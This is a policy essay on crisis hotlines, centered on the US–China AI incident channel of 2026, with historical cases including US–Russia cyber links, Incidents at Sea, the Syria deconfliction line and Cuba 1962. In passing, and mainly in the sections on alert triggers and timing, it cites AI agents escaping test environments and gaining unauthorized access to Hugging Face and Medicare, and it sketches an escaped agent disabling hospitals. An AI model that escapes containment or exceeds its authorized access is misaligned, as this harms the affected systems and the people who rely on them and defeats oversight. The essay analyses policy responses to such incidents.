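In June 2013 the United States and Russia created three links for cyber incidents. One connected the two countries' computer emergency response teams. Another ran through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged notices of missile launches. The third was a voice line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and an official on Russia's Security Council.

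On October 31, 2016, eight days before the U.S. presidential election, the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Moscow not to interfere in the vote. According to later press reports, the administration said in the message that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. The Russians reportedly asked for more information and promised to look into the matter.

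American officials saw no tampering with the vote count, but that is weak evidence that the line helped. Russia may never have planned any, and President Barack Obama had already warned Vladimir Putin in person in September. WikiLeaks kept publishing emails stolen by Russian military intelligence until the eve of the election. The line did carry the message, and Moscow answered. But the Americans were accusing Russia of something deliberate, and a guilty government could also promise to investigate. In the Liberty message, Washington had told Moscow about America's own conduct, which Moscow could check within hours.

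### From Woodside to Geneva

The idea of a US–China AI hotline goes back to November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about a channel for AI emergencies. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired the talks with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House.

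Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic question and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project.

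These accounts rely on two-year-old memories, and the officials quoted by name are American. Even they disagree about what the Chinese believed. Sullivan thinks Beijing really found loss of control abstract, because its companies concentrate on practical uses of AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. The incidents of 2026 could have changed Chinese minds if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is, the Chinese already understood the danger in 2024 and thought export controls mattered more.

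In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Just before President Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI but that its form was "yet to be determined".

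### The agreement of September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). On May 19, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) does not mention an emergency channel. The talks were slow to begin. On September 3, Xiao wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that it was remarkable for the two countries to have gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

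On September 20, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent described the proposal as a means of communication rather than a treaty. U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject the Chinese had pressed in Geneva. Beijing did not respond publicly at first.

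On September 24, China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed it in Geneva. The same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his term for AI, "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as a sign that the administration's public position did not match its private diplomacy.

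Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and their governments announced the agreement in separate texts. The White House published its text late on September 25, Washington time, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) followed with the Chinese text on September 26.

| Point | White House | China, as Xinhua reported it |
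|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Next session | An "exchange" by November 2026 | A "round" in November |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI-related incidents" |

Both texts record an agreement to create a channel later. Their different terms could matter when the two sides define an incident, even though the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A Chinese official might call a cheap hacking tool an AI system, while an American might say it was nowhere near super intelligence. Trump said Xi liked the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

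The texts left the practical questions open. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

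### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account in New York on November 10. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described an agreement to set up a direct line, which each government would use to warn the other of serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a week later nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

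Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, but it does not mention the channel. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human control of major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

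It is uncertain whether the promised November session took place. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for November 27, but no official account of it had surfaced by early December. The White House text had promised only an "exchange" by November, so American officials could say the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen fulfilled that promise. It would be harder to say the conversation was the "round" that China had promised.

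### The channel against the list of needs

| Need | Moscow–Washington line, 1963 | US–China AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named endpoints | A terminal in each capital, the American one in the Pentagon | No duty office announced. Bessent and He have led the talks. |
| Authority to speak | Prompt delivery to the head of government | Not stated |
| Authentication | Matching coded tapes, exchanged through embassies | No method announced |
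| Translation | Each leader writes in his own language, and the recipient translates | No arrangement announced |
| Usage rule | Emergencies | "Serious" incidents, with no public threshold and no stated duty to answer |
| Regular tests | Hourly | None announced |

Public evidence shows that the US and Chinese governments have agreed to build a channel, but not that one exists. They may have settled more in private, and a hotline can work without the public knowing which office answers it. But if an engineer at OpenAI or Z.ai discovers an escaped agent, the company has to know which official to tell, so keeping that office secret could delay the company's report to its government.

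The choice of negotiators is also a problem. In 2024, diplomats and White House security staff ran the AI talks. In 2026, the finance and trade officials who handle tariffs took over, and preparations for the November round went through the trade negotiations, according to 聯合新聞網. This has advantages, since Bessent and He already know each other and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. But neither man runs the agencies that would investigate an escaped agent. The trade truce also runs out in January 2027, after a two-month extension. If the alert channel depends on the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could disable it just when relations are getting worse.

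The right American security official might also be hard to find. KJZZ reports that Trump replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages in the United States. Each end of the hotline should therefore be an office staffed around the clock, so that the number still works after the office's director leaves.

Washington and Beijing can start testing the channel before they settle the harder questions about it. Testing would settle one of them, who will staff it, because each government would have to assign someone to the desk. Every week, the operators could exchange a made-up incident in both languages and time how long it takes to reach a senior official. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking. Tests would also show whether the recipient answers, which is uncertain because the Chinese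 military has left some calls from American officers unanswered.

### What each government wants from it

Bessent has consistently presented the channel as a way to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that American negotiators also intended to complain about cyberattacks directed by AI and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats. A channel could carry complaints as well as clarifications, but if Beijing received mostly accusations, as Moscow did in 2016, it would have little reason to treat the next alert as help.

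Li Yan (李豔) gives a Chinese account of the channel's purpose in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*. She directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. She proposes that the two countries warn each other of risks and report safety incidents to limit miscalculation. She cites AI models that broke out of their test environments as evidence that the danger crosses borders. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

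Both sides accept the basic purpose but differ over what should come with it. Li Yan wants to expand the joint projects to include research exchanges and common standards, and she criticizes countries that use core technologies as leverage. Some Americans want the talks to restrain China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has argued for safety agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and more modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. Brookings considers both ideas too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

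That judgment seems right for an incident channel, because a government can accept a warning about an escaped agent without agreeing to slow its own research. If Washington made the channel part of a bargain over limits, Chinese officials would have grounds for the suspicion Sullivan described, and American officials would probably reject a channel that Beijing tied to chips.

### What should trigger an alert

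Bessent's phrase "national security event" leaves each government to decide what qualifies, much as the 1971 nuclear agreement does. Experts interviewed by VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, suggested more specific triggers. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

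In the hospital case, Triolo's trigger would apply at hour 6, when the company's engineers know that the agent got out. Chan's might not apply until somebody connects the agent with the outage, because the engineers cannot see the harm from the company's side. The earlier trigger is better for prevention, but it could produce too many alerts. If every break-in with a tool like ARTEX required a message between governments, the staff would soon stop reading the messages carefully.

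One remedy is to limit the early trigger to agents that act without human orders and may still be running. That would cover the hospital case and OpenAI's access to Australia's Medicare system, if the victim had been Chinese. It would leave out most of the ARTEX attacks, in which people chose the targets.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction helps in deciding what to say, but investigators often cannot tell in the first hours which occurred. Her advice on urgency is easier to apply. She said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance, while duty staff could handle other incidents.

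None of these triggers works unless companies report incidents to their own governments. Triolo said Washington and Beijing would first need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents, and would also need technical staff to assess the reports. The United States still has no comprehensive federal rule of that kind.

### Is a line between officials too slow for software?

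The obvious objection to an AI hotline is that it would be too slow. The Hugging Face and ARTEX attacks showed that an AI agent can do a great deal within a few hours. In 1967, an answer over the US–Soviet hotline took about an hour, even with the leaders of both countries paying close attention. An AI agent may have moved on to another action before two governments agree on what it is doing.

Officials use the line to influence how the injured government responds, however, and ministers usually take days to decide on sanctions or retaliation. Engineers can stop the agent without the line, by closing accounts and blocking addresses. In the hospital case, the company's engineers know at hour 6 that the agent has escaped, and A's government has heard by hour 24. If the message then takes an hour to send and translate, B has it at hour 25, two days before its press is demanding retaliation.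 Making the line instantaneous would save one hour, whereas having the company tell its government immediately would save up to 18.

In real cases from 2026, OpenAI's warnings reached Hugging Face after nine days and Australia after twelve weeks. The difference in speed between a telephone call and an instant digital alert is trivial compared with these delays.

Speed still matters for technical advice. B's hospitals get their systems back at hour 9, so a list of addresses to block is much more useful at hour 7 than at hour 25. The list should go straight from the company or A's cyber agency to B's engineers, without waiting for a minister to approve the wording. The 2013 arrangement between the United States and Russia is a useful model because it gave technical teams their own link. B's engineers would also need the time of each update, because "The company has stopped some copies" may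 be accurate when A sends it but out of date when B reads it.

The argument for the hotline fails if the response is as fast as the incident. Suppose B's cyber command has standing orders to disable any foreign server that attacks a hospital, or has given the job to an AI system. At hour 6 it traces the commands to rented servers in A and within minutes shuts down the servers, along with everything else running on them. No message between officials could arrive in time to prevent that. B would have to build a delay into its own rules, for example by letting its defenders block traffic at once but requiring a minister's approval, and a call to A, before they damage anything abroad.

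## Military channels and the interests that keep them open

If state B's defenders have to call state A before they damage servers there, the call will probably be between military officers. A political hotline can carry any message and reaches someone who can decide for the whole government. A military channel links people who operate ships, aircraft or networks near each other. It covers only a few kinds of encounter and works best with signals whose meaning both sides have agreed on beforehand. For example, a captain who sees the agreed signal for launching aircraft knows what the other ship is about to do.

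Officers can often deal with a near-collision through military channels before a minister hears about it. But an angry government can order them not to answer the phone.

### Rules for hostile ships

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea, bumping ships on purpose and flying mock attacks on them. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the carrier USS Essex, killing everyone on board, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Washington had proposed talks that March. Moscow accepted in 1970, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

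According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep spy ships at a safe distance. It banned mock attacks, launching objects toward the other side's ships and shining lights on their bridges. Each side had to announce dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead. Naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, passed on information about incidents, and delegations met once a year to review them. During the first year, the two navies worked out signals for captains to tell each other what they were about to do.

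The rules leave much to judgment. The central one, quoted by Raynova (2016) in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, is that ships must remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision". The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances. According to the historian Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, they gave way when the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct, with the understanding that the two sides could revisit the question. In 2016 a former Russian admiral was still complaining that the agreement specified no distances.

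Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He took the figures from another naval officer's article and does not explain who counted the incidents or how. In 1985 John Lehman, the U.S. Navy secretary, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman wanted to confront the Soviet navy more boldly, so he had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of an agreement with it.

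The fall in incidents may have had causes other than the agreement. Relations between the superpowers were improving in 1972, and the Vietnam War, which had brought their ships close together, was ending for the United States. The autumn of 1973 offers better evidence of the agreement's effect, because nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. Pedrozo notes that no serious incident occurred between them despite high political tension.

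### What the annual reviews changed

The reviews let each navy complain privately. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) quotes Lehman as saying that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Soviets objected to the way American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. An American diplomat quoted in a later U.S. Naval Institute article said that in the mid-1980s a Soviet admiral admitted one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised to punish him. The admiral would have found that much harder if the complaint had first appeared in a newspaper.

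The meetings also continued when relations were poor. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS Harlan County, which was monitoring an exercise in the Barents Sea. The U.S. Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer replied that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow in May but skipped the lavish social program. Winkler writes that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

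The reviews could not restrain Russia once it wanted to intimidate. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. The agreement was then in force, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows that officers were still meeting five years later. A change in Moscow's aims better explains the flights than any flaw in the agreement, whose text had not changed since Lehman praised it.

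### Two lines that officers answered

Russia began bombing in Syria on September 30, 2015, in airspace that an American-led coalition was already using. Three weeks later the American and Russian defense ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety, which included a telephone line between the coalition's air operations center in Qatar and Russian officers in Syria. Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides in the civil war and agreed on little else, but both wanted to keep their pilots from colliding or shooting at each other.

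On September 17, 2016, coalition aircraft near the city of Deir ez-Zor bombed Syrian government troops, whom they had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called the hotline but waited to speak to his usual contact before explaining why. American investigators found that the delay lasted 27 minutes, during which the coalition carried out 15 of the day's 37 strikes. The bombing stopped within minutes of the officer delivering his message. The Americans had also told the Russians the wrong location before the attack, and so missed an earlier chance to catch the mistake. The attack killed dozens of soldiers, and a ceasefire arranged by the United States and Russia collapsed within days.

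In February 2018 American officers used the line again when pro-government fighters advanced on a base housing U.S. troops. The Russians said none of their soldiers were among the fighters. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of the force, which turned out to include Russian mercenaries. The line did not prevent the killing, but it let both governments treat the battle as something other than a clash between their armies. Russia had twice announced in 2017 that it was suspending the flight safety arrangement, the first time after an American missile strike on a Syrian airbase. American officials said contact soon resumed or had never stopped.

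India and Pakistan have a line between their directors general of military operations. Early on May 7, 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan in response to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. The Indian director, Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who brusquely turned him down and warned that Pakistan would respond severely. On the afternoon of May 10, the Pakistani director called Ghai. They agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea at 5 p.m. Indian time, less than two hours later.

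The same two generals had the same line on both days. By May 10, though, each government could tell its public that it had hit back, the next round of strikes looked more dangerous than the last, and American officials had spent days urging both sides to stop. President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, which India attributes to direct contact between the armies. Whoever persuaded the governments, someone still had to settle the ceasefire's start time and terms. Each side reported violations that night, and the generals spoke again two days later to maintain the ceasefire.

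### Two calls that China did not take

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, with 24 people on board. American officials, including the ambassador in Beijing, called their Chinese contacts for hours without getting an answer. A maritime safety agreement the two countries had signed in 1998 set up meetings but no emergency line. Chinese officers probably also did not dare to speak before their leaders had decided what to say. China held the crew for 11 days, until the ambassador negotiated their release.

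On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defense ministry later said the attack had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China could refuse that call in protest at little risk, because the balloon was already in the sea and nobody expected a second one to be shot down that afternoon. A Russian officer in Syria who ignored the telephone could have lost a pilot within the hour. Low risk also helps explain China's silence in 2001, when the plane was on a Chinese runway and its crew was in Chinese hands. A government seems most likely to answer when silence would soon endanger its own people. If an AI agent is attacking only B's hospitals, A is in a position like China's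 in 2001 and has little to lose by saying nothing in the first hours.

### Seat belts for speeding drivers

Chinese officials also object to crisis lines on principle. They argue that American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating so close to China, and that a line to make these operations safer would encourage more of them. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, the Chinese defense minister, Li Shangfu, said that foreign forces should avoid incidents by staying away. China repeated the complaint after maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) quotes a military statement that praised communication but also opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment".

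The United States replies that its forces go wherever international law allows and would do so with or without a hotline. Austin told the same conference in Singapore that talking is a necessity and not a reward for good behavior.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 close encounters a year, each with a 1% chance of a collision, and that 10% of collisions lead to fighting. Fighting would then break out about once in ten years. If a reliable line halved the chance that a collision leads to fighting, it would break out about once in twenty years, and the Americans would have to double their patrols to cancel the benefit. Nothing suggests that a phone line would lead them to do that, so the Chinese objection is weak as a claim about the risk of war.

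Beijing's position makes more sense if it finds some danger useful. Samuel Paparo, the admiral who commands U.S. forces in the Pacific, has said that China wants to create tense situations in the hope that foreign forces will leave. A government with that aim would lose something if encounters became safer, and Washington's reply does not address this. The U.S. Naval Institute article adds that the two countries also disagree about which waters are international, so their delegations tend not to answer each other's arguments.

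A version of this objection applies to AI. If B always forgave incidents that A reported, A's companies would have less reason to test their agents carefully. B can limit this problem by taking A's calls while still demanding compensation.

### Does the interest do the work?

A skeptic can turn these cases into an argument that military channels hardly matter:

1. A message limits escalation only if the other side answers it and acts on it.
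2. A government lets its officers do so only when it already wants restraint.
3. Two governments that both want restraint would hold back without the channel.

If all three premises are true, the channel adds nothing. The first is nearly true by definition. The India-Pakistan line is good evidence for the second, since it failed on May 7 and worked on May 10. But the restraint a channel requires can be very narrow. In Syria, the United States and Russia wanted opposite outcomes, but both wanted to avoid midair collisions, and that was enough to keep their line open.

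The third premise is false, because a government can want to show restraint without knowing that it is failing to. The coalition did not want to bomb the Syrian army at Deir ez-Zor, but was doing so without realizing it. It stopped after the Russian officer gave his message, though its interests had not changed. If he had given the message when he first called, he might have prevented as many as 15 strikes. Lehman's change to how American fighters approached bombers is a less dramatic example. Both navies already wanted to avoid accidents, but the Americans did not know which of their habits alarmed Soviet crews until somebody told them.

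Comparisons between pairs of rivals are much less reliable than cases like these. Suppose 10 pairs of rivals want restraint and would avoid a clash 90% of the time, while 10 other pairs do not want it and would avoid one 40% of the time. If only the first group sets up channels, the channels will appear to account for the difference, even if nobody ever uses them. The naval agreement may look more effective than it was for a similar reason. Pedrozo argues that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free access to the world's oceans, whereas the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. The Americans and Soviets would probably have got along better at sea than the Americans and Chinese under any rules.

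The published record of military channels is biased toward failures. Officials complain publicly when the other side does not answer, as the Pentagon did in 2023. A call that prevents a collision leaves no incident to report, and the reviews held under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because the navies kept them quiet.

Channels may also slowly change what the people involved want. Pedrozo thinks the agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige, which gave its admirals a reason to protect the agreement. The Pentagon lawyer's argument in 1980 depended on there being a meeting that the Americans would have had to cancel. These effects seem real but small. They can keep a routine meeting going through a few months of bad relations, but they probably wouldn't stop a government that has decided to attack.

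### The chip rule of November 2026

American and Chinese officers had few working contacts for most of a year after the balloon affair. Beijing had already canceled maritime safety meetings and talks between senior commanders in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2023, the two governments agreed to restore contacts. TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions* reports that two years later the countries' defense chiefs, Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, agreed that new channels were needed.

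Contacts became much more frequent in 2026. In August, Paparo met Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, in the first such in-person talks in two years. In September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments agreed to finish preparing a memorandum on crisis communication. A working group on the subject met in Washington on November 2 and 3. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the group's first meeting, while *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls it the fourth. It was probably the first since the September agreement. No text of a memorandum had appeared by early December.

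On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again in Shenzhen, the U.S. Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppliers also need licenses to send certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* cites an estimate that Chinese companies would otherwise have rented nearly a third of their country's advanced computing power overseas by the end of 2027.

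Beijing saw the rule as a breach of the two governments' tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. On November 17, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. Domestic politics may explain the rule's timing better than any message to Xi. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department scrambling to show it was tough on smuggling, days after a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive.

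The leaders still met warmly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports hand-holding and a brief hug. Naval officers from both countries held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai the same week, from November 18 to 20, so the military channel survived a serious quarrel over AI chips. This is useful evidence but a mild test, because when China breaks off military contacts, the cause is usually Taiwan.

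The AI talks were more vulnerable to the dispute. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the chip rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that statement suggests a split within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, which was supposed to exclude export controls. The chip rule may be why no official account of the November session has surfaced, but both governments have been secretive about the dialogue from the start.

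Replacing the negotiators would not fully separate the AI incident channel from the rivalry, because a notice can be evidence of a violation. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a data center in Malaysia, for example, Beijing would have to tell American defenders which servers to block. If those servers contained restricted chips, the Commerce Department would also learn where to look for a breach of the new rule. A Soviet captain who signaled a turn did not reveal evidence of a violation. An American promise to limit how the notice was used would help only if Beijing trusted it while American politicians were demanding a crackdown.

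### From warships to autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists on military technology, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the naval accord in a report for CNAS (2021). It would cover military systems that act without a human directing each move, such as drones and crewless boats. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes it as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of machine-learning systems, and suggests building it on the maritime talks that the United States and China already hold.

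The idea is still undeveloped. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement is feasible. At a workshop that followed, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined. The work continued in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report on measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

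Existing rules for military encounters leave a gap for uncrewed craft. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit its propeller. The American and Russian defense ministers spoke by telephone the next day. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that these maneuvers would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The simplest step would be to extend the existing rules to uncrewed craft.

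Extending these rules to autonomous craft is harder. An experienced captain can judge what "well clear" means in a given sea, but engineers have to turn the phrase into numbers. This revives the old Soviet argument for fixed distances, which each side could write into its software and check by radar. But a hostile captain who knows that a boat will turn away at 500 meters can repeatedly force it off course. The signals would also need authentication, or anyone with a radio could imitate them.

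The annual review would need a different schedule. A navy that changes its pilots' habits can expect the change to last, whereas a software update can alter the behavior of every drone in a fleet overnight. Officers would therefore have to meet after major updates as well as after incidents. They would also need a substitute for the Soviet admiral's promise to punish his pilot. A claim to have corrected the software is just as easy to make, and proving it could mean showing a rival the code, so the other side would have to watch how the drones behaved over the following months.

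A more basic problem is that such agreements may not cover those who cause the incidents. Pedrozo opposed a naval agreement with China partly because fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels did most of the harassing, and the 1972 rules would not apply to them. An autonomous incidents agreement has the same weakness, because companies, not militaries, ran the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare. Even where the rules apply, they might not hold in a major crisis. War on the Rocks reports that confidence-building measures seemed likely to fail at that point in scenario exercises, though uncrewed systems might then have a steadying effect, since a government that loses a drone has no deaths to answer for.

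The understanding on human control that Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen covers little of the risk from AI incidents. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A crewless boat swerving toward a destroyer is not obviously a major military action, but it could start one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. Officers need such scenarios before they can agree on signals, because they have to know which situations the signals are for.

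### Which AI incidents belong to officers

A military channel is the right one when soldiers might misread the incident or are the only people who can stop it. Few of the AI incidents of 2026 meet either condition.

| Incident | Who has to act | Where the first message should go |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous boat or drone closes on the other side's forces | Commanders on the scene | Military channel, with agreed signals |
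| An AI agent enters a network that carries military orders | Officers who may think an attack has begun | Military channel, with leaders informed at once |
| An AI error makes a missile warning system report a launch | Duty officers and leaders | The leaders' hotline and the military channel together |
| A company's agent shuts down hospital records | Engineers at the company and at the victim's cyber agency | A civilian technical link, then the AI incident channel |
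| Criminals use a tool like ARTEX | Police and network defenders | Ordinary police and cyber contacts |

In the hospital case, A should not use its military to contact B. B's ministers already suspect a state operation, and they would take a call from A's cyber command as a sign that A's armed forces are involved. A civilian agency could send the same list of addresses without giving that impression. China's record of breaking off military contacts over Taiwan is another reason for Washington to keep civilian incidents out of military channels.

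The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1989 when they signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990), which covered harmful interference with each other's command and control networks. Officers who detected interference could tell their counterparts, who had to stop it quickly if they found that their own forces were causing it. The rule applied to forces operating near each other, so governments would have to extend it to companies as well as armies, and to AI agents running on rented servers on another continent.

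Such a rule, like Article 3 of the 1971 nuclear agreement, would often require B to speak first, and B's officers may hesitate for fear of alerting A's spies.

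## Back-channel warnings

If B's officers are reluctant to tell A's armed forces about an intrusion, one of B's ministers could instead send a trusted friend to see someone close to A's leader. The friend can raise things that would be awkward in an official message, and either government can later deny that the conversation took place.

Secret messages can also go through official channels. When a leader sends a classified letter through an embassy, the public may never see it, but the leader's government cannot disown it. In mediation, a third state carries messages and may add its own proposals. Diplomats use the term "Track II" for talks among academics, retired officials and other experts who have no authority to speak for their governments. These experts can explain how their governments think, but one who delivers a message at a minister's request is acting as a back channel.

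### False assurances about Cuba

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. American spy planes photographed the missile sites in mid-October. On October 22, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

The Kennedys already had a back channel to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington, often met Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. That summer and early autumn, Bolshakov passed on assurances that Khrushchev would send no offensive weapons to Cuba. The Kennedys concluded that Moscow had used him to mislead them, and they dropped him. On November 5, the columnist Joseph Alsop described the affair in *The Washington Post*. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador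 to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin wrote that the details must have come from Robert Kennedy.

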